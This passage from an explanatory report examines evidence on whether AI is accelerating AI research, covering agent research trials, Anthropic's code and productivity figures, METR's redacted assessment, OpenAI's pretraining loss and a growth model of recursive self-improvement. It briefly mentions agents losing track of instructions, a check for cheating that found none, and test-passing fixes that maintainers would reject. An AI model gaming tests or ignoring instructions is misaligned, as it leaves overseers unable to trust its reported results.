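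The agents also made poor decisions about what to do next. A separate reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over with a new approach. Both left more than half of their credits unspent. They also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit. However, the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

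Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely. A software fault wiped the agents' working context 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other. However, when Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, it made nearly all the same mistakes. It did test its alarm on data that had changed naturally, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

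### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Weak models supervising strong ones | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents | Nine, each with a direction from people | One lead agent, with helpers |
| Time | Five days | Six days per question |
| Money | About $18,000 in all | $3,000 in credits per question, plus computing |
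| Feedback during the work | An exact score, without limit | AI reviews of drafts |
| Standard for success | Beat 0.23 | A paper fit for a leading conference |

The difference can't be due to the model, because the newer model did worse. The budget probably isn't the main reason either, since the shadow agents didn't use their full budget. Having nine agents work in separate directions must have helped, because if one gave up on a good idea too early, another might still find something.

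The feedback seems to matter most. An agent can use scores of 0.3 for one method and 0.6 for another to choose which to pursue, but repeated ratings of "weak reject" don't show whether its drafts are getting better. The standards were also very different. Anthropic's agents had to beat a week's work by two people, and conference reviewers didn't grade the agents' work.

Researchers could use the alarm question to separate these causes. They could score each alarm automatically on hidden data, then give the question to two copies of the same agent and show the scores to only one of them.

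### Harder targets and freer agents

A research problem can be hard for AI agents even when they can measure their progress, because they still have to think of a good idea to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on an October 2026 test of recent leading models by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training method that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They could measure their progress and ran experiments worth thousands of dollars, but the best agent achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain.

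Choosing a question, the first step, has had the least testing because people usually do it for the agents. In a study described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, people set only broad themes for 936 agents, which chose their own hypotheses and produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. The agents tended to choose small models and minor variations on existing tests. Twenty percent of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of comparable human papers.

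The agents' papers scored higher than the human ones for experimental rigour. But when agents reviewed each other's work from the text alone, they often missed errors in the code. They found more when they ran it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

### What machine-checked proofs imply

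AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, with proofs that a program can check line by line. The shadow evaluations therefore don't show that AI systems can't have new ideas or work through a long series of dead ends. But a proof checker gives them an advantage they don't have in most AI research.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at a problem, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. About 10 will be right. A proof checker finds those 10 and rejects everything else, so the low success rate only means using more computing time. A very good reviewer who accepts every right answer and only 1 percent of the wrong ones would also accept about 100 wrong answers, so about nine in ten accepted answers would be wrong. Without a more reliable check, making more attempts doesn't improve that proportion, because the accepted wrong answers increase along with the right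 ones.

Checks in AI research can also be slow and expensive. METR points out that the value of a new pretraining method may not be clear until a developer has spent millions of dollars on training. A method that works on a small model may also do nothing for a large one, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4, whereas a proof stays valid once checked. Proof checkers don't assess whether a theorem is worth proving, but mathematicians had long since settled that for the famous problems.

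Some AI research tasks, such as making a kernel faster without changing its output, can be checked almost as well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from work with a clear score, agents could greatly speed up AI development while remaining poor at open-ended research.

The history of the NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to this possibility. By METR's ratings, shallow and moderate ideas account for about a 21-fold speedup, and deeper ones multiplied that by only about 1.5. But many of the shallow ideas came from research done elsewhere. One contestant, for example, gained 30 percent mainly by switching to a newly released software library that others had developed.

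## How much AI speeds up its own development, and whether that could feed itself

The NanoGPT speedrun is public, but only the companies developing leading models can measure how much AI speeds up that work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released some of their figures, which cover four quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | What it measures | Figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | How much of the code AI writes | Over 80 percent |
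| Output per researcher | How much more useful work each person gets done | Eight times the code, but a smaller multiple of useful work |
| Speed of progress | How fast the models improve | About twice the earlier rate |
| Growth in that speed | Whether improvement keeps getting faster | No reliable figure |

Suppose Claude writes 80 percent of an engineer's code, but only the routine parts, which used to take 10 percent of her time. She can then do at most 11 percent more work. If half of her company's progress comes from bigger computers, its models improve less than 6 percent faster. If they then keep improving at that new rate, there is no further acceleration.

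### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

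Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code, but notes that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited. They include results from a recurring test in which each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These speedups apply to the test's code, but Anthropic's engineers had presumably already optimised the code that trains its real models, leaving much less to gain there.

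Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how eight times as much code affects research output. Suppose an engineer used to split her time equally between code and other work, such as planning and reading results. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code she produced. An eightfold rise therefore means that people now write far more code for each hour of other work. Under a common intermediate assumption, research output varies with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output.

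Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though he says others at METR disagree. His conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and in the middle case a researcher would get exactly twice as much done.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort in informal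 Slack polls, and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

People can also be right about how much AI speeds up their work and still overrate the value of that speedup. METR (2026) explains, in a May survey of AI use, that people take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly. A researcher who can make a chart in five minutes instead of a day may make twenty, although she used to think only one was worth a day's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter reading of such claims, in which a fourfold gain should mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood judged a gain of that size very unlikely.

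### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

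The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

News accounts give several ranges for the estimate, which measure different things. The 95 percent confidence interval for the estimate of 1.9 is 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the statistical uncertainty in one way of fitting the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

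METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the total speedup is twofold, AI alone would have raised the speed by a factor of about 1.8, and everything else would have added the remaining 0.2. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It heard that AI mostly helps human researchers and does little of the research by itself.

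Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the news site KSL, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should on a question this important, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

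Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the company's speed of progress. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speedup from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

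### Help from AI or a new way of training

The benchmark scores show that Anthropic sped up, but not why. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI started using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Nobody credits coding agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's faster pace may be the same one-time benefit, a year later.

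Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability have accelerated since 2023. Reasoning models appear to be the cause, since their scores rise two to three times as fast as those of other models.

METR grants that something other than AI may have started Anthropic's acceleration. But according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough can't explain why the acceleration has lasted. OpenAI's faster rate of progress also lasted, which weakens this argument. A new training method can evidently raise the rate of progress for a long time without much help from AI. METR may have better evidence that AI is responsible, but if so, it has been redacted.

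The online commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. This would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. The data are too sparse to distinguish this pattern from continuing acceleration, and the case for continuing acceleration depends heavily on three models that Anthropic finished between July and October and has not released.

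The index may also overstate overall progress, because most of its tasks have answers that are easy to check. METR's *Notes* include a March finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' bug fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

### A steep fall in pretraining loss

A different measure, pretraining loss, comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. A model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that it did not train on:

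loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

OpenAI tests its models on part of its own code that it keeps out of training. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the right token (a geometric average, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
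| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

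The ratio is so high partly because the earlier decline was so slow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with a lot of unused computing power available. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this account, but it explains the sudden change without any contribution from AI. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

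The measurement has also been questioned. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for changes in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average loss per token isn't directly comparable with another model's. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

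Even an accurate measure of pretraining loss would leave out much of AI progress, because later reinforcement learning doesn't change that loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
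| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but came third on the index. Speeding up pretraining sevenfold therefore doesn't speed up AI progress sevenfold, and the figure can't be compared directly with METR's doubling at Anthropic.

### Good's argument as a growth model

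Neither company's figures show whether the acceleration will feed itself. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs four premises.

1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
2. More research effort makes progress faster.
3. Improvements don't become harder to find so quickly that they cancel out the extra effort.
4. No other input, such as computing power, holds progress back.

A simple model from the economics of growth shows how the premises fit together. Let *A* be the capability of AI systems and *E* the effort that goes into improving them. Then

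growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as capability rises. If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to capability, and we can replace *E* with *A*:

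growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Each gain in capability raises the growth rate if λ exceeds β and lowers it if β exceeds λ. In the second case, growth slows even though AI is doing all the work and keeps improving.

If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, each doubling of capability takes about 7 percent less time than the one before (a factor of 2^(−0.1), or 0.93). If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7 percent more time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

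| Doubling | Months with λ = 0.6 | Months with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| 3rd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 6th | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| 11th | 6.0 | 24.0 |

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first, but they diverge. With λ = 0.4, progress continues but keeps slowing. With λ = 0.6, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. No real process can do that, so the model must fail at some point, but capability could rise enormously before then.

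The model also assumes that research effort grows in proportion to capability, which may be wrong. A small rise in capability could let AI take over work that it couldn't do before. If effort grew as *A*^1.5, the exponent would be 1.5λ − β, and even λ = 0.4 would produce acceleration.

METR distinguishes between how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the speedup to sustain itself. A July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a paper that uses economists' methods to study both questions.

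### Whether AI can do the research

AI can't yet make major advances in the most important parts of model training without human help, according to METR's report as quoted by KSL. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to. In the shadow evaluations, agents misjudged their own results on open-ended questions, which suggests one reason people still have to direct the work.

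How well agents compare with people also depends on the budget. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents made progress cheaply at first but fell behind people as spending rose. METR calls the budget at which the two are equally good value the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that it ranged from $0 to $3,300 for the six models in the test. A company that spent millions on those agents would have done better to hire people, though the agents of late 2026 are much stronger.

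Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks AI can complete in real work are far shorter than the benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where the case for acceleration is strongest.

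Forecasts of full automation have moved years earlier. In February, Kwa used a simple model to estimate that 99 percent of AI research would be automated by about 2032. By November, Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining research is no harder to automate than what came before, which is doubtful if companies automate the easiest work first.

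### How much effort a faster pace takes

More research effort seems to speed up progress, but much less than one might expect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled Anthropic's speed.

Cotra's calculation starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each accounted for half of the old rate of improvement. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra puts this multiple at 2.5 to 3, but allows for 2 to 3 because some of the speedup may have other causes.

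Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the faster rate. Cotra therefore estimates that the gain in labour needs to be perhaps tenfold, as if every researcher could do ten days of work each day.

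She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. But the staff polls are very weak evidence, and the tenfold figure depends heavily on assumptions about experiments. If AI had raised the overall speed by only 30 percent, the same steps would give a labour gain of about 2.6-fold before the allowance for harder problems.

Whether returns fall too quickly is the comparison between λ and β, and past research offers a way to estimate it. For capability to keep doubling on schedule while improvements get harder, effort has to rise with every doubling by a factor of

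2^(β ÷ λ)

With β = 0.5, this comes to 1.8 if λ is 0.6 and 2.4 if λ is 0.4. So λ exceeds β if companies kept up a steady pace with less than a doubling of effort for each doubling of capability, and β is larger if they needed more.

Anthropic has the records needed for such an estimate, including past gains in efficiency, staff numbers and computing power. METR saw them and says it observed no strong diminishing returns, but the public can't do the calculation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raised his estimate of the returns a little. He reasons that if AI labour doesn't fully explain the recent speedup, some of it must have come from improvements being easier to make than expected, as with reinforcement learning. But the success of reinforcement learning doesn't show that the next method will be as easy to find.

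### When experiments need computers

The most common objection to Good's argument is that research on AI runs on computing power, and thinking faster doesn't build more computers. Suppose a project takes four weeks of human work and four weeks of running experiments. If AI makes the human work *u* times as fast and leaves the experiments alone, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ *u*)

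which can never exceed 2. Cotra's square-root rule is more optimistic, because it allows researchers with plenty of labour to get more out of the same computers, for example by designing better experiments and catching bugs before a run.

| Speedup of the human work | Research speed if experiments always take as long | Research speed under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
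| 12 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The two columns are nearly the same when AI gives only modest help. They differ at the levels of help that an intelligence explosion would require, and nobody has data at those levels.

Davidson replies that progress has already roughly doubled in speed without hitting such a limit, which rules out the strongest versions of the objection. Cotra's figures support this. If better methods now arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast, research has already passed the ceiling of 2 in the example. However, at the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, methods would arrive about 1.6 times as fast, and the ceiling could still be there. A doubling is also no evidence against a ceiling of 5. Davidson thinks a later bottleneck was always more plausible, and that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

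METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

In the growth model, a shortage of computing power lowers the benefit of extra AI labour. Under the square-root rule with a fixed stock of computers, effort grows only as the square root of capability, so the exponent becomes λ/2 − β. Even with λ = 0.6, the exponent is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last. An explosion would then need either a larger λ or a growing supply of computers. Better methods ease the shortage somewhat by making each experiment need less computing power, so −0.2 may be too pessimistic.

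Cheaper experiments may not uncover every improvement. Davidson mentions that some methods may work only at large scale, so researchers can't discover them on small models. Training time also limits progress, since outside estimates cited by gw suggest that the largest runs usually take three to four months. Until companies shorten these runs, a better AI researcher produced by one run still has to wait for the next.

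### Why one doubling fits both outcomes

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We would expect a doubling of speed at the start of such a process, but also if AI tools sped up research once and progress then continued at the faster rate.

In the growth model, a tool of this kind doubles the constant *c*, which immediately doubles the growth rate, whatever λ and β are. If AI then does the research and capability doubles three more times, the growth rate rises to 2.5 times its original level with λ = 0.6 and falls to 1.6 times that level with λ = 0.4. The initial doubling is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether growth will later speed up or slow down.

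Current measurements also aren't precise enough to distinguish the two cases, which differ by about 7 percent per doubling in each direction. METR's interval for a whole year of progress runs from 1.5 to 2.8. OpenAI's history since 2024 shows that a rate of progress can double and then stay roughly constant.

Cotra points out that AI would have to contribute more each year to hold progress steady at twice the old rate, because improvements get harder to find and the human staff grows no faster than before. A company could therefore report ever larger gains in output per researcher while its models improved at a steady pace.

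The next few years of data will be more informative, provided companies publish the growth in computing power along with the scores. If progress slowed from twice the old rate to 1.6 times while computing power grew as before, that would count strongly against an explosion. A rise to three times the old rate would be harder to interpret. It could mean that λ exceeds β, but it could also come from AI taking over more of the work that people still do. That source of acceleration runs out once AI does all of the work.
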